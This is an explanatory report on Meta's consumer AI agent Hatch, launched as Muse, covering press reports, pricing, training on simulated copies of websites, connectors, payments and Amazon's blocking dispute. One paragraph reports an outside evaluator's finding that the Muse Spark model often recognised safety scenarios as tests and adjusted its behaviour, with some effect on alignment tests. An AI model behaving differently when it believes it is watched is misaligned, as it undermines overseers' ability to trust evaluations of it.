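# Meta's consumer AI agent Hatch: the August 2026 launch plans and what came of them

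## Background: AI agents and Meta's position in 2026

Hatch was the internal name for a consumer AI agent from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks for its user by operating other programs and websites. In late August 2026, the technology news site The Information, citing internal documents, described Meta's plans for the agent and for an upcoming AI model codenamed Watermelon. Meta launched the agent in the United States on September 8 under the name Muse.

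Meta has used the name Muse for a family of language models since April 2026 and for its consumer AI agent since September. The first of the models was Muse Spark. People message the agent in its own app or through WhatsApp. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, builds both the models and the agent.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot answers questions and finds information but leaves any action to the user. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) uses email to show how an agent differs. A chatbot can help draft a reply to a coworker, while an agent can in theory receive the coworker's message, work out an answer and send it without step-by-step instructions.

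If a user asks for dinner for four to be ordered and delivered by seven, with one vegetarian in the group, a chatbot replies with a few restaurants and perhaps a suggested order, and the user does the rest. An agent instead works through a loop.

The language model in an AI agent can only produce text, so an ordinary program carries out the actions. This program gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, which are other programs the model can call, such as a web browser or a delivery service's ordering system. To order dinner, the model might write a plan (find restaurants that deliver by seven, check for vegetarian dishes, fill a basket, pay) and then, in a fixed format, a call to a restaurant search tool. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then uses the request, the plan and the results to produce the next call, which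 opens a menu. If that menu has no vegetarian main course, the model can open another restaurant's menu without a programmer having to anticipate the problem. Once the basket is full, at a total of, say, $94, the agent can either place the order or show the user the basket and ask for approval.

Much of designing an agent is deciding when it should stop and ask the user. An agent's bad order costs $94 and leaves someone without dinner, which is more serious than a chatbot's bad restaurant tip that wastes a minute. But an agent that asks before every step saves its user very little work. The loop also costs money, because every run of the model (engineers call it inference) uses computing power. Even this small errand takes six or seven runs, where the chatbot needed one.

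### OpenClaw

OpenClaw drew wide attention to AI agents in early 2026, and reports on Hatch later said that Hatch was patterned on it. Its maker, Peter Steinberger, is a software developer who had already spent 13 years building a company. He described OpenClaw as a "playground project". It spread very fast. By mid-February, according to MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*, it was barely a month old and on its third name, after Clawdbot and Moltbot.

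Part of OpenClaw's appeal was that it could carry out tasks, such as managing a user's email and working with calendars and messaging services, according to The Next Web's *Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*. It was also open source, so anyone could read, change and run the code. Rentier Digital's *Peter Steinberger Chose OpenAI Over Meta*, a blog post by an enthusiastic user, said it had 180,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. A star takes one click, so the number is better evidence of developers' curiosity than of daily use. OpenClaw agents also posted to one another on Moltbook, a Reddit-like network. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", the supposed moment when AI permanently overtakes human intelligence, though a news story on LexisNexis noted doubts about how much humans were steering the posts.

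The obstacle for most people was having to run OpenClaw themselves. One user, writing on Rentier Digital, kept it on a virtual private server, a rented machine in a data center that the customer sets up and maintains. This is routine for a programmer but too difficult for nearly everyone else. The user must also connect the agent to private accounts and take responsibility for whatever it does there. Steinberger more or less conceded the point on his blog, steipete.me, where he wrote that his next aim was "an agent that even my mum can use". He said this would take much broader changes and a lot more thought about safety.

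Steinberger wrote this in a post announcing that he was joining OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as an employee. OpenClaw, which OpenAI already sponsored, would pass to a foundation and stay "open and independent". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the same arrangement in a statement that Mijares Torres (2026) quoted on February 15 in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*. Some accounts wrongly say that OpenAI acquired OpenClaw. Meta seems to have wanted Steinberger too. He had spent the previous week talking with the major AI labs, and Rentier Digital reports that he argued with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about code editors for ten minutes on their first call.

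### From Llama to Muse Spark

Meta came to agents from a weak position in language models. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed most reviewers. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that Meta later admitted it had obtained some of the models' published test scores with specialized versions it never released to the public. Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding Meta's whole AI operation. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, which worked on model development for most of the leading labs, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer.

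Meta announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a staff memo on June 30, 2025, which Fortune (2025) published in full. Led by Wang, the division combined the teams behind Llama, Meta's long-standing research group, its AI product teams and a new lab for the next generation of models. Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, joined to run products and applied research. The memo also named 11 researchers Meta had hired, most of them from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The division suited work on agents because it included both the model developers and the consumer product teams that an agent depends on.

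The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out on April 8, 2026. Unlike Meta's earlier Llama models, which were open-weight and could be downloaded, modified and run by anyone on their own machines, Muse Spark was closed. It ran in Meta's own assistant, and the only outsiders with direct access were selected partners in a private preview. In Kahn's judgment, this made it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), its announcement for the general public, Meta said it hoped to open-source later versions. Developers who had built on Llama were worried, according to *Life After Llama*, an analysis of the release. The change matters much less for a consumer agent, because its users never handle the model themselves.

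Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, taking fourth place behind two models at 57 and one at 53. It did worse at coding, scoring 47 against 57 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta's separate technical post, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), listed "long-horizon agentic systems" among the model's gaps, meaning tasks that run through many turns of the loop. That was an awkward weakness for a company about to sell an agent. *Life After Llama* reports two better signs. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark narrowly led a web search benchmark, at 74.8% against 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also used only about 59 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) to complete the Intelligence Index, compared with 116 million for GPT-5.4 and about 158 million for Claude Opus 4.6. When every errand takes several runs of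 the model and there are millions of customers, using fewer tokens may matter more than a few points on a leaderboard.

The technical post also reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had examined a version of Muse Spark from shortly before the launch and found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had observed in any model. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as a test and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested, which bears on how far anyone can trust safety tests of such a model. Meta's own follow-up found early evidence that this awareness affected behavior in a small subset of alignment tests, none of them about dangerous capabilities, and the company went ahead with the release.

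Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July. Zuckerberg said the focus was on "strong agentic and multimodal models at very low cost", but the model still trailed the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding leaderboard (Fortune, 2026). On August 10 Meta returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, and said developers would get access to the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

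### What Meta was spending

Meta raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending, which goes largely to data centers and their equipment, three times during the year. On January 28, it forecast $115–135 billion, up from $72.2 billion in 2025, and attributed the growth to Meta Superintelligence Labs and the core business (Meta's fourth-quarter results, 2026). On April 29, it raised the range to $125–145 billion, mainly because components had become more expensive (Meta's first-quarter results, 2026). On July 29, it raised the range to $130–145 billion (Meta's second-quarter results, 2026), and this forecast was still in force when The Information's report appeared. On October 21, Meta raised the low end again, making the range $135–145 billion, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

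Meta's actual capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was about $86 billion, already more than in all of 2025. To reach the October range, it would have to spend another $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth quarter, far more than the $34.9 billion it spent in the third. The spending strained free cash flow, the cash left over from operations after capital spending, which fell from $8.5 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $784 million a year later and to negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The same data centers train the models and serve Meta's advertising business, so these totals reflect its investment in AI as a whole and give little indication of what Hatch cost.

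### "Personal superintelligence"

Zuckerberg describes the purpose of the spending as "personal superintelligence", a phrase that had already appeared in the June 2025 memo. A month after the memo, in Meta's public letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he contrasted the idea with the view that superintelligence should be directed centrally towards automating all valuable work. The fullest account of the idea is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published on August 10, 2026, about four weeks before the agent's launch.

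In the essay, superintelligence means AI with abilities beyond those of humans. It is personal because each individual has the use of one and sets its goals, rather than a company, a government or the AI itself. In practice this is an agent that would "work 24/7 on your behalf" on health, finances, career, relationships and running a home. Zuckerberg gives the example of an agent that plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at the weekend, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions as they bake. He also makes three commitments that a product can be measured against. Meta would offer free versions within reach of billions of people, users who wanted more computing power would pay a price set by a continuous auction, and a fully private mode would prevent even Meta from seeing a user's information. Zuckerberg gave no dates for any of these. He also did not discuss how Meta makes money.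 PPC Land, a trade publication on advertising, found that the 6,542-word essay never used the word "advertising". Meta took in $59.4 billion from advertisers in the second quarter.

The product reflects Zuckerberg's view of AI safety. He argues that because people's values conflict, no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, however carefully it was trained. He thinks safety has to come from a balance of power among many agents with different owners and aims. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases without deserving to, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Alignment in AI research usually means getting a system to act on its designers' intentions or on human values. In Zuckerberg's account, it means that each agent shares its own user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He also argues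 that people will hand sensitive tasks only to agents they trust, so once billions of people use and scrutinize such agents, alignment with individuals' interests will have been solved.

That last step is the weakest. Wide adoption would show that people trust their agents, but not that the trust is deserved, since an agent can serve its user badly in ways the user never notices. A good record with groceries is also weak evidence of how a far more capable system would behave. Critics derided the essay as fantastical. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked Chan and Ortutay what made Meta think that anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable" than people.

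## What the reports of May and August 2026 said

Before the launch, most of what the public knew about Hatch came from one reporter, Jyoti Mann of The Information. Mann described the agent on May 5, 2026, its possible price on June 3 and its launch schedule on August 24. The May report relied on people familiar with the work, the June report on internal documents and an unnamed source, and the August report on internal documents. Documents are usually better evidence of what a company intends, because a person may know only one part of a project. But planning documents can go out of date within weeks, as at least one of the dates in these reports did.

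### Two reports on May 5

The Financial Times published its story first. Bloomberg Law's summary of it, *Meta Plans Advanced ‘Agentic’ AI Assistant for Consumers* (2026), is time-stamped about three hours before Mann's article. The newspaper's unnamed sources said Meta was building a highly personalized assistant for its more than 3 billion users and would run it on Muse Spark. One said some staff were already testing it, and another said the goal was a product similar to OpenClaw.

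Mann reported in The Information that Meta was building "a consumer version of the AI agent OpenClaw" and called the project Hatch internally, though the name might change at launch. The most specific details came from a single source, who said that Meta was aiming for internal testing by the end of June and was training the agent on simulated copies of real websites, including DoorDash and Outlook. Mann also reported that Meta was building a separate shopping tool for Instagram, with its own deadline.

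The two accounts seem inconsistent, because one had staff already trying the assistant in early May and the other had internal testing as a goal for the end of June. Babu, who summarized both stories for Reuters that day, wrote that Meta hoped to complete internal testing by then, which would resolve the conflict. But Mann wrote only of "the goal of internal testing by the end of June", and Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’* took this to mean that Hatch should be ready for testing by that date. Perhaps a small group had an early version and a wider trial was to follow. The two sets of sources may also have been describing different software, since Meta confirmed neither account. The company did not immediately respond to Reuters.

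The South Korean news site DigitalToday summarized some of the May report's technical content. Meta was trying to improve Hatch's judgment about when to act without waiting for instructions, the amount of information it could handle at once, and its memory from one conversation to the next. All three are common difficulties for agents. The text that builds up over a long errand can exceed what the model can take in. Memory between conversations needs a separate system, typically one in which the program around the model saves notes and adds the relevant ones to later inputs, so that a user who mentioned a nut allergy in May does not have to repeat it in June.

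On an earnings call the week before, Zuckerberg said Meta was building a personal agent and wanted to offer agents that understand people's goals and "work day and night" on them. He also said that tools like OpenClaw were too complex for ordinary users, according to DigitalToday. The two reports added that Meta already had people working on a specific product and a date for testing it.

Meta had also tried to acquire agents built by others. Gizmodo and DigitalToday say it sought to buy OpenClaw. In December 2025 it acquired Manus, an agent from a Chinese startup, but by May the Chinese authorities had intervened and the deal was at risk of being cancelled, a risk Meta did not face with an agent built by its own staff.

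### Early versions on Anthropic's models

According to the May report, Hatch relied at that stage on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, models made by Meta's competitor Anthropic. Meta planned to replace them with Muse Spark by the launch. DigitalToday's summary of May 6 and The Next Web's *Meta plans to launch its OpenClaw rival within weeks* (2026) both trace the use of Anthropic's models to The Information, so Mann's report of May 5 appears to be the first to mention it.

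A company can develop an agent on one model and sell it on another, because the program around the model can call Claude as easily as Muse Spark. Meta's engineers could therefore build the tools, approval steps and simulated websites around a strong outside model while their colleagues improved Meta's own. Switching models still takes work, because models differ in how reliably they format tool calls, how soon they abandon a task and how often they stop to ask the user. Instructions tuned for Claude may work badly with Muse Spark, and passing a test with one model is little evidence that the other will pass it.

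DigitalToday wrote that Meta was training Hatch "on" the Claude models, while The Next Web wrote that Hatch was "running on" them during development. If Hatch ran on Claude, then Claude determined each step of an errand. Training on Claude could instead mean using Claude's answers as examples for another model to learn from. AI companies generally forbid competitors to use their models this way. The Next Web's wording is more plausible because both outlets also report a planned switch to Muse Spark, which would make little sense if Claude had only supplied training examples. The Financial Times' statement that Muse Spark would power the assistant also fits this reading, as a description of the finished product.

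Meta used Claude even though its own model, Muse Spark, had been out for almost a month when the May reports appeared. The reason was probably quality, since Meta itself had listed long agentic tasks among Muse Spark's gaps. Developing Hatch on Claude would also have given Meta's engineers a standard to measure their own model against. But the arrangement was unlikely to last for a product meant for billions of people, because Meta would have been paying a rival for each step of every task. The Next Web described this as renting the capability instead of owning it.

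### The June report and a missed date

The June 3 report is mostly about price. The Information wrote that Meta was "considering" charging up to $200 a month and that Hatch "could launch" with several tiers. PYMNTS's *Meta Eyes $200-Per-Month Price Tag for Hatch AI Agent* attributes these details to internal documents and one unnamed source.

Meta was then planning a broader US launch for July, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Hatch AI agent could cost up to $200 a month*, a summary of the same report. The Decoder added that Hatch was also meant to power future hardware, including new smart glasses and an AI pendant that Meta expected to test internally in spring 2027. Hatch did not launch in July. Nothing suggests that Mann misread the documents, and software projects commonly slip by a month or two, but readers had reason to treat a new launch date in August as provisional.

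### The report of August 24

The Information's *Meta Plans to Launch ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Platform in Coming Weeks* opens with two claims that most later coverage repeated: Meta planned to launch Hatch "as soon as the next several weeks" and was "targeting October" for its next AI model, Watermelon. Mann attributed both to internal documents that The Information had reviewed.

Only the opening of the article is available without a subscription. Most people learned the other details from outlets that summarized it, among them The Decoder, The Next Web and The News International's *Meta’s new Hatch AI agent* (2026). Some of these summaries are further removed from the documents than they look. The Next Web took its description of the dashboard from another site, RuntimeWire, and Channel Insider's *Meta Readies Hatch AI Agent With a Possible $200 Premium Tier* (2026) took the timing of a WhatsApp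 test from the Indian outlet Firstpost. A dozen articles that agree may therefore all rely on a single original article.

The phrase "as soon as" gives an earliest launch date but no latest one. The News International and Channel Insider both narrowed the launch to late August or early September. Some of the other claims were much firmer than others.

| Claim | Status when reported | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
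| Launch of Hatch within several weeks | Planned | Internal documents, August |
| Use of outside services such as DoorDash and Outlook | Planned, with training on simulated sites | One person in May; internal documents in August |
| Replacement of Claude by Muse Spark | Planned | The May report |
| WhatsApp feature for other companies' agents | Planned, with a limited trial possible that same week | The August report |
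| Release of Watermelon | Targeted for October | Internal documents, August |
| Premium tier at up to $199.99 a month | Considered | Internal documents, June |
| Dashboard of tools built by the agent | Seen in early prototypes | Internal documents, August |

The price was the least settled of these details. Meta had only "considered" it, and The Next Web called it "a proposal, not a price list". A dashboard in an early prototype was something designers had tried, and many such designs never ship. The October target for Watermelon was firmer, since teams at Meta were presumably working towards it, but it depended on how training went. The Information could not establish whether Watermelon would join the Muse family or come out under another name. Channel Insider pointed out that none of the five outside companies had announced any integration with Hatch.

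A Meta spokesperson declined to comment on the documents, according to The News International, and Channel Insider noted that the company had not publicly confirmed the product, its launch date or its price. Zuckerberg's essay of August 10 had not mentioned Hatch by name.

A second newsroom, Business Insider, added support on August 27, when Hugh Langley reported on an internal memo he had obtained. The Next Web summarized the memo the next day. It described an agent that has its own computer, works in a virtual workspace and keeps working after the user closes the app. The memo listed email, Instagram and OpenTable among the services the agent connected to. The Next Web noted that this list differed from the one in earlier coverage and that Meta had confirmed neither. The two lists need not conflict, because Mann's source in May had named websites that Meta simulated for training, while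 the memo listed services that the agent would connect to. Meta could train the agent on a copy of Etsy without offering a connection to Etsy.

Meta's Hatch shares its name with an existing product that helps service businesses manage sales inquiries. Yelp bought the company behind that product in January for $270 million, plus $30 million to retain employees. On August 28 The Next Web clarified its article to say that the two were unrelated and that Hatch was only Meta's internal codename.

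### How plans became facts in later coverage

Claims tended to grow firmer as one site summarized another. ClawBeat's *Meta's paid AI agent Hatch launches soon* (2026), a digest of The Decoder's article on the August report, is typical. Mann had written that Meta was "targeting" October for Watermelon, but ClawBeat wrote that the model was "scheduled for October". ClawBeat also wrote that Hatch was "designed to integrate with" DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit, Yelp and Outlook. Readers could easily conclude that the connections existed or that the five companies had agreed to them, but Mann's source had described practice on imitation websites in May. Even The Next Web, which was careful about the price, wrote that Meta "plans to launch" the agent in its headline and "will launch" it in the summary just below.

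Two reports also mixed up details of Hatch and the Instagram shopping tool, which Mann had reported as separate, with a launch planned before the fourth quarter. Engadget's *Meta's AI agent plans reportedly include an OpenClaw competitor* presented shopping on Instagram as something Hatch would do. On Substack, the newclawtimes headline *Meta Building OpenClaw-Style Agent for 3 Billion Users, Targeting Q4 2026 Launch* applied the shopping tool's deadline to the agent and changed "before" the fourth quarter to "in" it, though the newsletter's text had both points right. Anyone who relied on the headline would have expected the agent in October at the earliest, about a month after it arrived.

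Trend Hunter's *Meta Launches Its Hatch AI Agent* (2026) made the strongest claim about timing. It appeared on May 14, almost four months before the launch, and despite the headline, the article began by saying Meta was "reportedly developing" the agent. A notice on the article said its author had used AI assistance. The article cited only Engadget and repeated Engadget's mix-up about shopping.

Tech Jack Solutions' *Agentic AI News* wrongly described "Open Claw" as a second Meta agent, for automating business work, and analyzed Meta's supposed "dual-track strategy" at some length. The article warned several times that its claims were unconfirmed and came from a single paywalled source, The Information, but Tech Jack Solutions had introduced this error itself.

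Ramesh (2026), in *Meta to develop an AI agent platform Hatch for task completion*, wrote that Hatch would work as an assistant inside Instagram and WhatsApp. This was half right, because people can message the finished Muse agent through WhatsApp. The August report, as other outlets summarized it, had treated the WhatsApp feature as a separate project for other companies' agents.

### Timeline from May to the launch

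In the last days before the launch, Pearl (2026), in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, relayed a Wired report that Meta was urging employees to use the new agent while easing off "tokenmaxxing", the practice of pushing staff to use as much AI as possible. In the same period, The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts* described extensive work to make the agent safe before its release. Sriram (2026), in *WhatsApp could soon have third-party AI agents working for Android users*, reported that WhatsApp was testing other companies' agents on Android by launch day.

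| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 5 | The Financial Times reports that Meta is building an assistant similar to OpenClaw. About three hours later The Information names Hatch. |
| June 3 | The Information reports a possible price of up to $199.99 a month. Meta's plan at this point is a broader US launch in July. |
| End of June | Meta's target for internal testing of Hatch. |
| July | Meta releases Muse Spark 1.1. The month ends without a launch of Hatch. |
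| August 5 | Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code, an agent for programmers. |
| August 10 | Zuckerberg publishes his essay on personal superintelligence. |
| August 24 | The Information reports a launch within several weeks and an October target for Watermelon. |
| August 27 | Business Insider reports on an internal memo about an agent with its own computer. |
| Early September | The Information describes Meta's safety work on Hatch. Wired reports that Meta is urging employees to use the agent. |
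| September 8 | Meta launches the agent in the United States as Muse, 15 days after the August report. |

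## Acting in DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit, Yelp and Outlook

Meta built simulated websites to train Hatch that imitated DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit, Yelp and Outlook, according to the May report in The Information. These sites cover much of what people might want an agent to do, such as ordering dinner, buying a gift, asking strangers for advice, finding a plumber and dealing with email. The report gave the five as examples, so Meta may have copied other sites. Meta could have copied them without their owners' help, so the copies aren't evidence of a partnership.

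### Why developers train agents on copies

An agent typically learns from thousands of attempts at a task. On the real DoorDash, each attempt would send out a courier, and on the real Outlook it would send somebody an email. The developer could not undo either before the next attempt. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026), which describes a similar project at Microsoft, gives two more reasons not to train on real sites. Real sites change constantly, so a task may be different by the time the agent tries it again. The developer also sees only the screen, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent succeeded.

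In a copy, the developer owns the database, so a program can do the scoring. Suppose the task is to cancel Thursday's meeting with an accountant and email the accountant a reason. The program compares the database before and after the attempt to check that the meeting is gone from both calendars and that one new message has gone to the accountant. An agent that only reports canceling the meeting scores zero. The program then restores the database so that the next attempt starts from the same state. Microsoft graded its agents this way. For tasks that only asked for information, its checker accepted sensible rounding, such as $288 for $287.62.

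Microsoft built twelve of these environments. Ten imitate whole applications, including email, a calendar, a bank, a home rental site and a discussion forum based on 2.55 million real comments. The other two each focus on one difficult control, either the date picker or the nested search filter. Microsoft had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempt the tasks, kept only the attempts that passed the database check, and trained a much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, to imitate them. The smaller model's average success rate in the simulated environments rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4.

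The gains were smaller on real websites. The same small model went from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web, two standard sets of tasks on live sites. Microsoft says this is because these tests mostly involve reading public pages, while its copies trained the model to change things behind a login. That explanation seems fair, because when Microsoft added an imitation of a code-hosting site to the training, success on the real GitHub rose from 58.5% to 63.4%. If copying shopping and food delivery sites helps in the same way, Meta had good reason to copy the sites its customers would use.

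Training on a poor copy of a site can make a model worse, however. Microsoft trained models on simple and detailed imitations of two sites, then tested them on the originals. On the recipe site Allrecipes, training on the simple copy lowered the success rate from 80% to 75%, while training on the detailed one raised it to 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the simple copy made no difference and the detailed one raised the rate from 48% to 65%. The Hugging Face test had only 37 tasks, so that gain is about six tasks. Still, Microsoft plausibly argues that a model can learn bad habits from a simple copy, such as repeating a click that does nothing, because early choices there have no later consequences.

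Increasing the training data from 6,400 to 20,000 recorded attempts on the same copies barely changed the WebVoyager score and lowered the other score, while adding new kinds of sites kept improving the WebVoyager score. An agent trained only on five copies would probably have struggled with the rest of the web.

Copies also lack the defenses that many real sites use to slow down or block automated visitors. Microsoft ran its live tests both with and without a hosted browser service that gets around such blocks. Before any training on the full set of copies, the small model scored 66.5% on WebVoyager with the service and 50.9% without it. Being blocked therefore lowered the score by about 16 percentage points, roughly three times as much as the training raised it.

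### Connectors and browsers

The Muse agent can act in another service through a connector, which sends requests to the service's programming interface, the part that other software can use directly. It can also open the service's website in a browser and click and type as a person would.

To set up a connector, the user typically signs in on the service's own page and approves a list of permissions, such as reading email but not sending it. The service then issues a digital key that is limited to those permissions, which the user can cancel later. The French AI company Mistral offers such a connector for Outlook, which can read and send emails, according to its *Connect tools with Connectors*. When the user asks what arrived from the landlord this week, the model requests messages from that sender and date range, and the service returns only those messages.

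Answering the same question in a browser takes many more steps, because the model has to read each page, as text or as an image, and choose something to click before it gets the next one. The Muse agent does this in its own browser. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes the browser as running on a dedicated virtual machine, or simulated computer, in Meta's cloud.

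The extra steps make browser use less reliable. If each step works 98% of the time and any error ruins the task, a task that takes three connector requests succeeds about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for a task that takes 20 browser actions. Real agents do somewhat better because they can notice and correct mistakes.

| | Connector | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sends | Requests in a fixed format | Clicks and typing on ordinary web pages |
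| Permission from the service | Necessary, since the service must offer the interface and can withdraw it | Not technically necessary, though the service may object or block the agent |
| What the agent can do | Only what the interface allows | In principle, whatever the user could do on the site |
| Reliability | High for supported tasks | Lower, especially on long tasks |
| What breaks it | Expired permissions, changes to the interface, missing functions | Redesigned pages, pop-ups, unfamiliar controls, bot detection |

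Some companies are working on combining the two. *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents* (Mecozzi and Kaliski, 2026) describes how the payments company used WebMCP to speed up agents' purchases in a browser. WebMCP lets a web page offer functions that a visiting agent can call directly, so the agent does not have to work out which button to press. WebMCP still depends on the site's owner wanting agents to use the site.

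It is only partly clear how the Muse agent could reach the five services at launch. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, says people choose which apps to connect but names none of the five. AInauten's news digest *Meta Introduces Muse, an A.I. Agent That Can Send Your Emails* gives Facebook, Instagram, Spotify and OpenTable as examples of connections. That fits the August memo, whose list included email, calendars and Spotify, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Meta Trials Consumer AI Agent for Everyday Online Tasks*.

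Outlook is the most likely of the five to have had a connector, because it provides email and calendars and other companies' agents already connect to it. But none of these reports lists the email providers, and Meta could have started with Gmail alone. None of them lists DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit or Yelp as a connection either. Without a connector, the agent could use a service only through the browser, and only if the site did not block it.

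Meta added connectors for Shopify, QuickBooks, Slack and Stripe on September 29, when it launched a version of the agent for small businesses, as Cross (2026) reports in *Meta Muse for Small Business Links Shopify and Stripe*. Outside companies can also build their own connectors, so whether the agent can act in DoorDash and the other apps is largely up to the companies that run them.

### One purchase from request to delivery

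Suppose a user messages the Muse agent on a Monday to ask for a gray wool blanket for their sister's birthday, priced under $90 and delivered by Friday.

The model makes a plan, opens its browser and searches several shops. A separate agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything that leaves the virtual machine. Hatch rules out one blanket because it is polyester and another because it would arrive the following Tuesday. Of the remaining two, it picks the one at $85 with free shipping over the one at $79 plus $9 for shipping. It puts the blanket in the basket and fills in the delivery address, then stops, because Meta designed it to check with the user before any purchase. If the user has closed the app, Hatch waits with a message giving the shop, the item and the total.

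Once the user approves, payment goes through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, which holds the user's real card. More than a million businesses can accept Link directly, and Link issues a virtual card for use at other shops, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026). The virtual card is a card number that works in a shop's usual payment form but only once, so thieves who later steal the shop's customer records can't use it. Meta also says that the agent can use stored payment details without seeing them. Presumably the software around the model fills in the card number, so the number never appears in the text the model reads.

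The shop then ships the blanket as it would for any customer. On eligible purchases, Link covers lost or damaged items and price drops, and offers free returns. Free returns matter most with an agent, since a one-time card number doesn't help if the agent chooses a blanket the user doesn't like.

Most of what could go wrong would happen before the payment. The shop might sell out while the agent waits for approval, or its site might have an odd calendar for choosing the delivery date. Microsoft's small model completed 34% of tasks with unfamiliar date pickers, and 54% after training specifically on other date pickers.

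Meta has since added another way to pay. On September 22, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) reported that Muse users would be able to check out through Shop Pay at stores that run on Shopify's software. By mid-October, Link handled payments for about 200 agents, including xAI's Grok Bot, according to *How AI Assistants Are Spending Real Money* (Konrad, 2026). Yang writes in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe's lead has put the credit card companies "on edge".

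### How online services have responded

Amazon's dispute with Meta is the clearest test of what happens when a large site does not want the Muse agent, though Amazon is not one of the five services. On the evening of Sunday, September 20, twelve days after the launch, Amazon began blocking the agent from its store. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that users saw a pop-up about an "unauthorized AI agent" that was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

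Amazon complained that Meta had never told it the agent would access the store, that the agent did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and save customers' login details. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a line of text in each web request (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*). Amazon also objected that the agent could look through a customer's account pages and past orders if the customer asked it to.

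Meta did not respond to reporters about the block. Its launch announcement had said that passwords go into secure storage and that the agent has "no visibility" into them. This only partly answers Amazon's complaint that Meta's system keeps passwords, because the system could keep a password that the agent cannot see.

Amazon had already had the same argument with Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent. In November 2025, Amazon published a statement that such applications should "operate openly" and respect a service's decision about whether to take part. It compared them to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which work with airlines. Its statement about Muse ten months later repeated much of this almost word for word. Perplexity answered that customers want good products at low prices, delivered fast, and that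 shopping by agent is the next step. PYMNTS's *Amazon and Perplexity Clash Over Use of Third-Party AI Shopping Agents* quotes it demanding "the right to offer it". Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* summarizes Perplexity's underlying argument that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so customers who may log in and buy something may also send software to do it.

Both arguments have some force. People do have others shop for them, and few would think a human assistant needed Amazon's consent. But an agent company with millions of users is more like a travel agency than an assistant, and a shop has an interest in knowing who is handling its customers' accounts. Requiring agents to identify themselves is a modest demand in itself, but it also makes them easy to block, which in practice gives the site a veto. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, and critics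 suspect that the company's rules serve to protect it from competition.

Amazon also sued Perplexity, and the case has so far gone badly for Amazon. On August 4, 2026, the federal appeals court for the western United States lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's agent out of Amazon's store. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On September 10, the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's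 *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court lifted the order but did not dismiss the case, contrary to what Deutscher writes. In an amended complaint filed on September 21, Amazon relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the judges.

The ruling may help Meta less than it helps Perplexity. According to The Interline, it rests partly on the fact that Perplexity receives Amazon's content from the user and not directly from Amazon. The Muse agent's browser runs on Meta's computers, so Amazon's pages go to Meta's data center first, and a court might find that Meta is the one accessing the site. The ruling also limits only what Amazon can ask a judge to forbid, so Amazon can still block agents by technical means.

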